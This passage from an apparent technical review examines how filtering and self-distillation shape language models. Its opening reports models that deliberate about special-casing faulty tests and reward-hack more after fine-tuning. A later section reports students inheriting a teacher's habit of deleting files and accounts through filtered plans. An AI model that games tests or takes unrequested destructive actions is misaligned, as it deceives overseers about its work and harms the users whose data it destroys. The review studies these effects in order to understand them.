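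The reasoning in the examples may explain this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the accepted attempts, said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one attempt, which called for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, the model considered a workaround for the faulty test, decided to start with the correct logic, and wrote the function correctly. The filter accepted the program, and fine-tuning taught the model to write the deliberation as well as the code.

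The same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o, so the effect did not come only from hidden signals peculiar to GPT-4o-mini. They lowered hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but in every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Readers proposed several other explanations:

- **The filter missed some hacks.** The experimenters had found and removed two or three that the judge overlooked. They saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was necessary.
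- **The filter changed the mix of problems.** If it mostly removes problems where hacking is natural, the rest may be ones where talking about a hack is as far as a model would go. Taking one honest attempt out of ten keeps many of the hack-prone problems, which weakens this explanation without excluding it.
- **The training moved the effect of the instruction into the model.** Developers already do this on purpose, by generating text under a detailed prompt and training without it. The surprise is that the effect survived the removal of every example in which the instruction had visibly worked.

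The obvious next experiment is to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If the extra hacking disappeared, the reasoning would be the likely cause. The experimenters agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

A model that fitted the filtered examples exactly would never hack on the training problems, since every example ends in an honest program. Hacking increases because a short round of training changes some things faster than others. One commenter suggested that the model's habits of reasoning are easier to change than its final answers, which then follow the new reasoning. If so, longer training might eventually reduce hacking. The experimenters think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

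### Traits without visible traces

In the coding experiment, a reader could find suspicious sentences in the training data, but a trait can also transfer through text that seems unrelated to it, which is called *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. In one, a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Similar transfer occurred through computer code and mathematical reasoning. Harmful traits also passed through number sequences after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

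Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a preference when their meaning was fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. A judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Training on the remaining paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral copy. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been chance.

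The dolphin-loving model then paraphrased insults to dolphins, and the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The neutral copy's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so repeated mention of dolphins was not the cause.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied how actions, rather than preferences, transfer between models. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks. They removed every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe" or named a destructive tool, and trained a student on the rest. Given ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

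Part of this came from the style of the plans. The teacher wrote short plans that committed immediately to a single action, and a student that acts without investigating will sometimes delete things. To separate the effect of this style from that of the deletions themselves, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but replaced each deletion with a reversible action. When agents could investigate before acting, that teacher's student chose a destructive action first in 4.9 percent of cases, compared with 24.9 percent for the student of the deletion-trained teacher. The results varied greatly between runs. In the first experiment, three students trained the same way scored 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent.

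A second filter, which used a language model to check every remaining plan for destructive intent, removed 1 of 1,200 and did not reduce the transfer. Dang and colleagues consider whether the keyword filter itself introduced information about the teacher. It had discarded 39 to 84 percent of the teacher's plans, removing some tasks from the data entirely, so the pattern of what remained might reveal the teacher's habits even though each plan was harmless. But transfer persisted in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering is not necessary for the effect. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait.

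### What depends on the set-up

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to these results. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its parameters and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Nief and colleagues trained students on number sequences at many ranks. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low or high ones, and absent when they trained all of the model's parameters.

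How often a student mentioned its teacher's favored animal also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, and in 12.9 percent when the experimenters removed the prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent.

Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result may not extend to full fine-tuning. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Neither result shows how much of a trait would survive in a large developer's own training.

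Blocking a known route may not reliably stop the effect where it does occur. *A balloon effect* (2026) held constant the number values that had carried a teacher's preference. In one pair of traits, students of the raven-loving teacher then leaned towards snails more than students of the snail-loving teacher did. In another pair, the remaining effect was zero or weakly reversed.

With or without LoRA, a filter changes how common a property is only if attempts with the property pass at a different rate from attempts without it. Unsound reasoning fails more often than sound reasoning, so an answer check reduces it. In the coding experiment, every attempt came from a model instructed to cheat. Keeping only the honest attempts could remove the visible cheating, but those attempts would still have been written under that instruction.

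In the simplest loop, where a model is trained on its own successful outputs under its usual prompt, the generator has no distinct trait to pass on. The risk of passing one on arises when developers generate the data with a special prompt or a differently trained model. For instance, the developers of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 train a fresh copy of their base model on filtered text from a descendant of that base. Subliminal transfer is most common between models that share a base. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student on ambiguous tasks, because inspecting the teacher's text can miss the trait.

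## Reasoning written with hints the model will not have

Developers often give the model that writes the training data information the trained model will not have, such as the answer to the problem. This is called *privileged information*. Reasoning written with it can be correct in every line and still be a poor example, because the hint influenced the choice of steps.

Suppose a model is given a full solution to the baker's problem and then writes its own. It will open with "3 × 12 = 36" and never try adding 3 and 12. A model trained on this text learns to commit to a first step immediately, but on a new problem it has no solution showing which first step is right.

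In principle, a hint could be harmless. If a model responded to the answer a exactly as probability theory requires, its chance of writing the reasoning c for a question q would follow Bayes' rule:

p(c | q, a) = p(c | q) · p(a | q, c) / p(a | q)

This is the distribution of reasoning in accepted attempts, so the hint would yield the same training set as sampling and filtering, with far fewer attempts. But a model with the answer in its prompt doesn't do this calculation. It continues a text that already contains the answer, and the reasoning in such text tends to justify the answer rather than derive it.

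### The answer as a hint

When a model fails a problem, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and has it try again, a step Zelikman and colleagues call *rationalisation*. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct and asks for the reasoning. The researchers then remove the mark from the training example, as if the model had found the answer without it.

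Hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. Hinted explanations covered 8.5 percent of the training questions, but the share the model solved without hints also rose, from 69.7 to 78.2 percent. Hints also let the model learn to add numbers of several lengths at once instead of one length after another. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. Hinted solutions covered 0.5 percent of those questions, and the run with hints also had ten more rounds, so this difference is weak evidence either way.

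A hint also makes the verifier less effective. A model that knows the answer can copy it even if its reasoning implies a different one, so checking the answer filters out almost no unsound reasoning. In the earlier example, only 1 percent of unaided attempts were sound, but 17 percent of those that passed the check were. Hinted attempts would improve on that only if more than 17 percent of them were sound. Zelikman and colleagues saw some of this effect even in addition problems, where errors in the working were less likely to lead to a wrong answer when the model had the hint.

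*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on reasoning written with and without access to the answer. The student trained on hinted reasoning more often stated its answer early and then argued for it, even on test questions where it saw no answer. On the 387 questions that all the compared models solved, it did this 9.4 percentage points more often. Hinted reasoning was also about 29 percent longer, so a developer can't detect the problem by looking for short solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead proposes measuring how strongly the known answer anchors the reasoning.

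### A full solution as a hint

A full solution can change the writing much more. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that thinks at length before it writes up a solution. They chose 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts, then varied what the prompt contained. They also counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "hmm":

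| Added to the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The write-up of a solution, without the thinking before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the hint was the full solution, uncertainty words became rarer even relative to length, falling from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens. The write-up alone, about 640 tokens long, had a much smaller effect.

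Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without a hint, or on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. These are the scores on four mathematics tests, in percent:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| 800 unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
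| 800 solution-guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every response in both sets had a correct answer, so checking answers could not have distinguished the harmful set from the nearly harmless one. Because the unguided set did little harm, we also know that fine-tuning on 800 examples does not always cause this damage. But the guided responses differed in more than their expressions of doubt. They were about a sixth as long and lacked many of the false starts, alternative approaches and checks that those expressions usually introduce.

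### Whether expressed doubt matters

To test the effect of doubt on its own, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO training without providing a solution. They gave each occurrence a weight of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct attempt. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than in training guided by solutions. Suppressing these words is therefore enough to cause some harm. The smaller drop may mean that the model found other ways to express doubt. The test can't isolate the effect of the words, because a model that stops writing "wait" may also stop rechecking its work.

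In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the doubt in another way. They told five models to reason without expressing any, kept 800 correct responses from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own responses. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50.0 to 30.0. The other three models, which had no special training in long reasoning, started at 13 to 17 percent and ended at 3 to 10. The test has only 30 problems, so each of these three solved only two to four fewer.

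These prompts contained no solution, so correct responses written in an unusually confident style can cause the harm even without a hint. The filter may have contributed too, because problems that a model can solve without expressing doubt are probably easier than average. The comparison was with the original models, not with models trained on ordinary responses to the same problems, so it can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of easier problems.

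The companion paper also tested adding doubt. The researchers took failed attempts by two base models, cut each one off partway and let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase did not identify the error, but about 15 percent of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. When the cut came 90 percent of the way through, almost none recovered without it.

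Most expressions of doubt are false alarms. In four reasoning models, only 16 to 37 percent of the corrections made without a visible error occurred when the reasoning had gone wrong. A model can therefore do without some of its doubt. For example, ordinary GRPO reduced Qwen3-8B's use of uncertainty words, while its scores on AIME and AMC stayed about the same. Reasoning from a writer that already has the solution doesn't show which doubts are worth keeping, because that writer needs hardly any of them.

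### Where guidance helps

The other experiments by Kim and colleagues used *on-policy self-distillation*. The student writes its own attempts without a hint, but the token probabilities used to correct it come from a teacher, a copy of the student that can see the solution.

When the hint was the full solution, this training reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 by about 40 percent of its original value, while GRPO raised it slightly. The reduction was 12 percent for Qwen3-8B and 46 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, both in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. The two copies disagreed more than usual where the model expressed doubt, with disagreement of up to 6.8 times the average at the word "Hmm".

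Kim and colleagues asked the copy with the solution to include more uncertainty. In written responses, this raised the number of uncertainty words from 8.8 to 31.4 and the length from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens. That is about 10 uncertainty words per thousand tokens, much closer to the unguided rate of 14. Training with this prompt still substantially reduced performance, so adding uncertainty words evidently doesn't restore the exploration that is lost when the model already has the solution.

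Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments on science questions, tool use and programming, in which the same kind of self-distillation beat GRPO and produced shorter answers with fewer expressions of doubt. They attribute the difference from the mathematics results to how varied the problems were. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions but only six types, and the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. The mathematics set had about 14,000 problems, and the model was tested on new ones.

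To check this explanation, they varied the number of mathematics problems used to train Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly scored well on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, however, performance dropped more when the model had trained on fewer problems. A developer who tests only on familiar kinds of problems could therefore conclude that guidance works and miss that the model has become worse at other kinds.

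When self-distillation improves a model on new mathematics problems, the solution shown to the teacher may not be the cause. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) varied the hint and the thinking mode separately in three sizes of Qwen3. The largest gains came when a teacher in thinking mode trained a student that answered without a separate thinking stage. Teachers that saw only the problem often did at least as well as teachers that also saw the solution. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, on average across five model settings, showing the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem worked better than showing it the correct answer.

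*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, ranks hints by how much they presuppose the solution and places a complete worked solution among the riskier ones. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) accordingly replaces the solution with structured guidance on approaching the problem.

### Problems the model cannot solve alone

The strongest argument for hints is that they let models learn from problems that would otherwise contribute nothing to training. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 3-billion-parameter models a question and its final answer, and asked them for an explanation. It then trained the models to produce the explanation from the question alone. One version added this imitation training to GRPO, which gives the model no information about correctness when every attempt at a problem fails.

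On the hardest level of MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 23 percent of the test problems within four attempts after this training. The figure was 12 percent when expert solutions replaced the model's explanations, and 2 percent for GRPO alone. The original model solved 9 percent with 128 attempts.

These baselines look low, because Yadav and colleagues' smaller model from the same family scored 12.5 percent on the hardest level after GRPO training. Some of the advantage over GRPO alone may therefore come from the set-up. The comparison with expert solutions is more informative because both methods added imitation to the same GRPO training. In a second version, which used DPO, explanations also beat expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons.

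Zhou and colleagues argue that good training text must be reasonably likely under the current model and must make the right answer more likely than the model's usual reasoning does. They say hinted explanations meet both conditions, whereas expert solutions are too unlikely under the model and the model's own failed attempts don't make the right answer more likely.

They use Bayes' rule to prove the second condition for explanations. Let X be the chance that the model gives the right answer after a given piece of reasoning. The average of X is E[X] for unaided reasoning and E[X²]/E[X], which is at least as large, for reasoning drawn according to Bayes' rule. The earlier rise from 0.25 to 0.5 in the baker's problem, where only the opening changed, is an example.

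The proof assumes that the hinted model follows Bayes' rule, but prompting a model with the hint only approximates this. X also doesn't measure soundness. An explanation that states the answer in its first line makes the right answer almost certain, so it meets the second condition but gives the model nothing it can use on a new problem.

Several differences could explain why hints helped in ExPO but did so much damage in the experiment with 800 guided responses. Kim and colleagues' model could already produce correct solutions without help, so the guided responses replaced better examples. Zhou and colleagues' models rarely solved the hardest problems, so the alternative to a hinted explanation was usually a failed attempt. The hint in ExPO was also smaller. It gave only the final answer, so the model still had to work out the steps, while Kim and colleagues' hint included a full solution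 with its thinking.

The models also started with different reasoning habits. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B relied on long exploration with frequent doubt, and training on short, confident examples taught it to stop. In the companion paper, models without training in long reasoning corrected themselves in fewer than 1 percent of their responses. Zhou and colleagues did not count expressions of doubt, but their instruction-tuned models probably had less of this behaviour to lose.

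GRPO kept testing Zhou and colleagues' models on unaided attempts, so a habit that worked only with the answer in view would lose reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of guided responses does not correct such habits. In the DPO version, Qwen's score on MATH rose from 54.3 percent with the original explanations to 60.4 percent with new ones written as the model changed.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. The case for hints is strongest when the model can't otherwise solve the problem, the hint is no larger than necessary, and the model gets further training on unaided attempts. The evidence doesn't support replacing a reasoning model's own successful attempts with solution-guided ones just because the guided ones are shorter or easier to collect.

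### Search scores and missing dead ends

Tree search can introduce privileged information without putting a hint in any prompt. To score an unfinished solution, Xiang and colleagues complete it 128 times and count how often the result matches the known answer. The search may abandon a line of reasoning because its score is low, even though nothing in the text looks wrong. If a model is trained on the written-out search without the scores, its training text includes the change of direction but not the reason for it. The model can't calculate such scores later, because that requires the answer. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the scores from the text alone, although its predictions are less accurate.

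Deleting the dead ends from a finished search similarly hides information, because the remaining steps may depend on what the deleted ones revealed. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes only a few sentences, but it begins by choosing a line that divides the points roughly in half, and the reason for this choice becomes clear only later. Few contestants solved the problem, and those who did explored many cases first.

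*Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) compared two kinds of training data on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model learned from the best solution to each of 500,000 problems, and another learned from complete searches, including dead ends and some searches that failed. After the same number of training steps, the second model solved more problems. But its examples were longer, so it trained on more text and could do more work before answering.

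Xiang and colleagues describe similar results on mazes. On small mazes, models trained only on the final route did about as well as models trained on the whole search, but they fell behind as the mazes grew. In another experiment they cite, small language models learned from mathematics solutions in which half the steps came after a deliberate mistake and a signal to go back. These models solved 94 percent of hard problems, compared with 78 percent for models trained on error-free solutions. They had 124 million parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large models.

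Hints can also shorten a search without removing all its dead ends. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gave a Countdown model the first few steps of the best solution and let it search from there. Longer hints produced more successes, but the model assigned lower probability to the resulting text, which can make that text harder to learn from.

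Shortened searches can be as good as complete ones for training, or better. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that trimming redundant stretches of reasoning made fine-tuning more effective. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a Countdown model trained on shortened searches performed as well as one trained on full searches. Deleting text is much less risky when the later steps still make sense without it.

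A short solution can fail that condition even if it contains no mistakes, because the remaining text may not support each next step well. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models to find shortest paths from either efficient or deliberately inefficient reasoning. The models trained on inefficient reasoning learned sooner to avoid unnecessary steps, possibly because the efficient examples explored equally long paths in random order, which made each next step harder to predict.

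## Why the range of solutions narrows

Models trained on accepted attempts often produce less varied solutions. Exact success conditioning can't cause this on its own, because it keeps the accepted solutions in their original proportions. In practice, though, developers draw few samples, models fit them imperfectly, a change that helps with one problem affects others, and repeated rounds of training compound the loss of variety.

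Researchers measure narrowing either by comparing the texts of several attempts at the same problem or by using pass@k, which depends only on how often the model solves each problem. The two measures can give different results. A model that solves a problem the same way every time has a pass@k of 1 on it, so average pass@k falls only when success rates on some problems drop close to zero.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 15.5 percent and its pass@256 is about 96 percent. If training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent and pass@256 falls to 50 percent. Researchers call this pattern *diversity collapse*, although these scores don't measure how many different solutions the model has to the first problem.

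### Chance losses in small samples

The simplest cause is chance. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to produce either of two correct solutions to a problem, and in each round a developer draws four accepted attempts and fits the model to them exactly. In the first round, there is a 3/8 chance that the four attempts split evenly, a 1/2 chance that they split three to one, and a 1/8 chance that they all use the same solution.

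We can measure variety by the chance that two new attempts use different solutions. This is 2x(1 − x), where x is the share of attempts that use the first solution, so it starts at 0.5 when both solutions are equally common. It stays at 0.5 after an even split, falls to 0.375 after a three-to-one split and falls to zero if all four attempts use the same solution. Its expected value after one round is 0.375, a quarter less than at the start.

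Each later round removes another quarter of the remaining variety on average, whatever the current mix, so about a tenth (0.75⁸) is left after eight rounds. By then, one of the two solutions has disappeared in nearly nine runs out of ten. It can't come back, because the model no longer generates examples of it to train on. The verifier favours neither solution, so chance determines which one survives. Biologists call the equivalent process in small populations *genetic drift*.

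With n accepted samples per problem, the expected loss of variety is 1/n per round, so a hundred samples would lose only about 8 percent in eight rounds. Rare solutions are more likely to disappear. A solution that makes up 1 percent of the accepted attempts is missing from four samples 96 percent of the time and from a hundred samples 37 percent.

The numbers in this example are made up. A real language model would probably lose variety more slowly, because it doesn't fit four examples exactly and it learns general habits from thousands of problems at once.

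### A head start for common solutions

Drift has no preferred direction, but incomplete training favours whichever solution is already more common. A toy model of the baker's problem shows why. Its three possible outcomes are the sound method, with probability 0.15, doubling the 8, with probability 0.10, and a wrong answer, with probability 0.75. Each outcome has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

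The three methods' shares of the accepted attempts are 0.60, 0.40 and 0. One step of imitation changes each method's score in proportion to its share minus its current probability. These differences are +0.45, +0.30 and −0.75, so the score of the more common accepted method rises more than that of the other. After one step of size 1, that method is 1.74 times as likely as the other accepted method, up from 1.5.

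Further steps on the same data would bring the ratio back to 1.5, because that is the ratio in the data. If the developer draws new attempts after the first step, the new data have the wider ratio, and the next step widens it to about 2. RLVR draws new attempts frequently, so it takes few steps on the same data that could undo the widening. Here the sound method gains share, but an unsound method would gain share in the same way if it started out more common.

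Training for longer on a fixed data set can also make the model fit that data too closely. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, or passes through the data, and then applied GRPO. The best pass@10 that GRPO reached fell steadily from 0.806 after the shortest fine-tuning to 0.481 after the longest. Models that had scored better on pass@1 before reinforcement learning tended to end up worse. GRPO learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail, and a model whose attempts vary little produces fewer such mixed groups.

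### Interference between problems

Neither of these effects explains why a model would stop solving a problem altogether. For that, training on one problem has to change the model's behaviour on another. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), a short derivation gives the size of this effect for a small training step:

change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

Here η is the step size and A is the weight that training gives to attempt y at problem x. K is the dot product of two gradients, one for y and one for attempt y′ at another problem x′. It is positive when the same change in the parameters makes both attempts more likely. A correct solution to x′ can lose probability when training reinforces an attempt that conflicts with it (K < 0) or discourages a failed attempt that resembles it (K > 0). Only the first can happen in success-only imitation, where A is never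 negative.

Nguyen and colleagues measured interference during RLVR. They collected four responses from the base model to each training problem and tracked how each update changed the probability of the correct ones. The updates increasingly lowered that probability. Pass@1 kept rising on four mathematics benchmarks, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

A model that merely changes its wording will also give the base model's old solutions less probability, so a lower probability doesn't prove that the model has lost ability. Nguyen and colleagues provide more informative evidence by comparing pairs of checkpoints from the same run, where stronger interference went with a larger fall in pass@128. They also found that RLVR mostly reinforced solutions to problems that the base model already solved often, and made the model worse at the rest. As a remedy, they trained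 only on problems with a low chance of success and penalised moving away from the base model's behaviour, which raised pass@k in a run where ordinary GRPO lowered it.

A model is especially likely to lose its solutions to problems it rarely solves, because those solutions seldom appear in training. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls problems with a success rate between roughly 0.2 and 10 percent *boundary* problems. At a rate of 1 percent, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92 percent of the time, and GRPO then gives all eight a weight of zero. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters. If a rare solution becomes much rarer before training reinforces it, the model may never sample it again.

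Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on competition mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent on average, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by 39 points. The size of that loss is doubtful, because the paper reports 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems in total.

To test the explanation, Zhou stopped applying GRPO to problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts, and instead penalised the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour on them. Pass@256 rose to 73.0 percent and pass@1 to 29.0 percent. Leaving the same problems out of training raised pass@256 only to 70.5 percent in a single run. This fits the interference account, because leaving a problem out does not protect performance on it from updates on other problems.

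### What repeated rounds do

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tracked the variety of Mistral-7B's answers through six rounds of self-improvement. In each round, the model answered mathematics questions, and the researchers trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Although the training used both, part of its objective directly imitated the correct answers. In the ordinary version of the method, variety fell from round to round.

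Drawing 50 attempts per question instead of 10 made the loss worse. Drawing more attempts doesn't by itself reduce drift, because drift depends on how many attempts the developer keeps, and both versions kept at most five pairs per question in each round. Drift alone therefore doesn't explain why the larger pool did worse.

Qin and colleagues then made two changes. They chose training examples from the attempts of all earlier rounds as well as the current one, and they selected for variety. To do this, they first removed responses that were very unlike the others, because these might be poor solutions, and then repeatedly added the response that most increased the variety of the chosen set. With 50 attempts per question on GSM8K, the two changes together raised one measure of variety among correct answers, based on distinct word sequences, from 0.309 to 0.448. Pooling the rounds without selecting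 for variety did not help consistently.

This 45 percent increase barely changed the share of questions the model could solve in 50 attempts, which went from 97.5 to 97.2 percent. On the harder MATH problems, variety rose by 13 percent and the share fell from 60.6 to 58.6 percent. A model can thus write its solutions in many new ways without solving more problems.

### Fewer errors or fewer solutions

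Developers want some loss of variety. If a model used to give eight different wrong answers and now gives the right one, its attempts are more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated this improvement from narrowing among correct answers. They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training.

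The Think version learned to reason at length, and the Instruct version to answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Versions called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, converted them to numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and measured the average distance between the vectors. This table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each stage:

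| Version | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety during fine-tuning. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and fine-tuning it on broader data recovered some of the lost variety. DPO then removed most of what had been recovered. RL-Zero kept the most variety but improved much less. Its versions answered 49 to 61 percent of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 93 percent for Think and 56 percent for the base model.

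Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss by repeating the measurement on correct responses only, for six tasks with checkable answers. If training had only removed errors, the correct responses would have stayed as varied as before. In mathematics, 57 to 64 percent of the loss was also present among correct responses and was therefore real narrowing. The share was 83 percent for following precise formatting instructions, 38 percent for the short programming tasks in MBPP, and under 10 percent for HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The general measure of meaning may understate narrowing in code, because Think's correct HumanEval solutions were quite similar in program structure.

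The study doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Think's fine-tuning data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so Olmo learned to imitate them instead of its own successes. Two teachers may write in a narrower range of styles than the base model, even without a filter. The measurements also compared only the final responses, not the reasoning, so two solutions that reached the same response by different routes would look identical.

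When a model's answers vary less, asking it the same question several times also helps less. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was still far more accurate, so losing this benefit did no harm there. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy because that answer was often the misconception.

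Switching off Think's written reasoning made the model less accurate but didn't restore the lost variety. The narrowing therefore doesn't come from reasoning before answering, and developers can't reverse it just by asking for a direct answer.

### Training past the point of benefit

How long a developer trains a model also affects the range of solutions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69 to 77 percent, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the drop in pass@256.

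Over the run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 percent. Suqin Yuan and colleagues argue that further training on such problems can't improve pass@256. If a problem has success rate p, a small increase in p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. Even at p = 1/8, pass@256 is so close to 1 that it has almost no room to rise.

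Raising p further on a problem would not lower pass@256 on that problem, so any drop must occur on other problems. The account therefore depends on interference between problems. It explains why so many updates do not improve pass@256, but not how they lower it.

#### Bayesian Boundary Gating

As a remedy, Suqin Yuan and colleagues propose *Bayesian Boundary Gating*, which weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. The problem's true success rate p is unknown, since training provides only a count of m successes in n attempts. The method starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after the n attempts, and averages k(1 − p)^(k−1) over the updated distribution.

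For a problem with no successes, the average weight is k(n + 1)/(n + k), or about 8.7 with eight attempts and k = 256. One success lowers the weight to 0.27, and two or more lower it below 0.01, so nearly all of the weight would go to problems with no successes. The experiments used k = 16, the geometric midpoint of the evaluation range of 1 to 256 attempts. Scaled to add up to 100 percent, the weights are then 67 percent for no successes, 23 for one, 7 for two and 2 for three. Problems with four or more successes do not contribute to the update.

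After this training, the gated model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the base model solved 16 within 256 attempts, a model trained with GRPO solved 14, and the gated model solved 19. However, the gated model had a lower pass@1 than the GRPO model, scoring 37.1 percent compared with 39.6 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Each method had only one training run, so differences of two or three AIME problems are weak evidence.

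The gated model also used a training method that gives successes less than a third of the usual weight, which by itself reduces the loss of pass@256. Adding gating to that method raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 74.6 to 78.5 percent and lowered pass@1 from 38.2 to 37.1 percent.

Success-only imitation can't use this scheme in full because most of the weight goes to problems with no successful attempts, where training can only make the failed attempts less likely. A developer who keeps only successes could still stop training early. In the experiments, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 recovered part of the performance lost at high k but lowered pass@1 by two to three points.

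### When the target itself is narrower

On-policy self-distillation can narrow the range of solutions a model produces, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied a version in which the teacher receives one of the student's correct attempts as a demonstration.

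GRPO rewards every correct attempt equally. A teacher with a demonstration in view prefers attempts that resemble it. Common solutions supply most of the demonstrations, so they get most of the support. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that the ideal self-distilled policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by the exponential of

E[log(p(y | x, d) / p(y | x))] / (1 + β)

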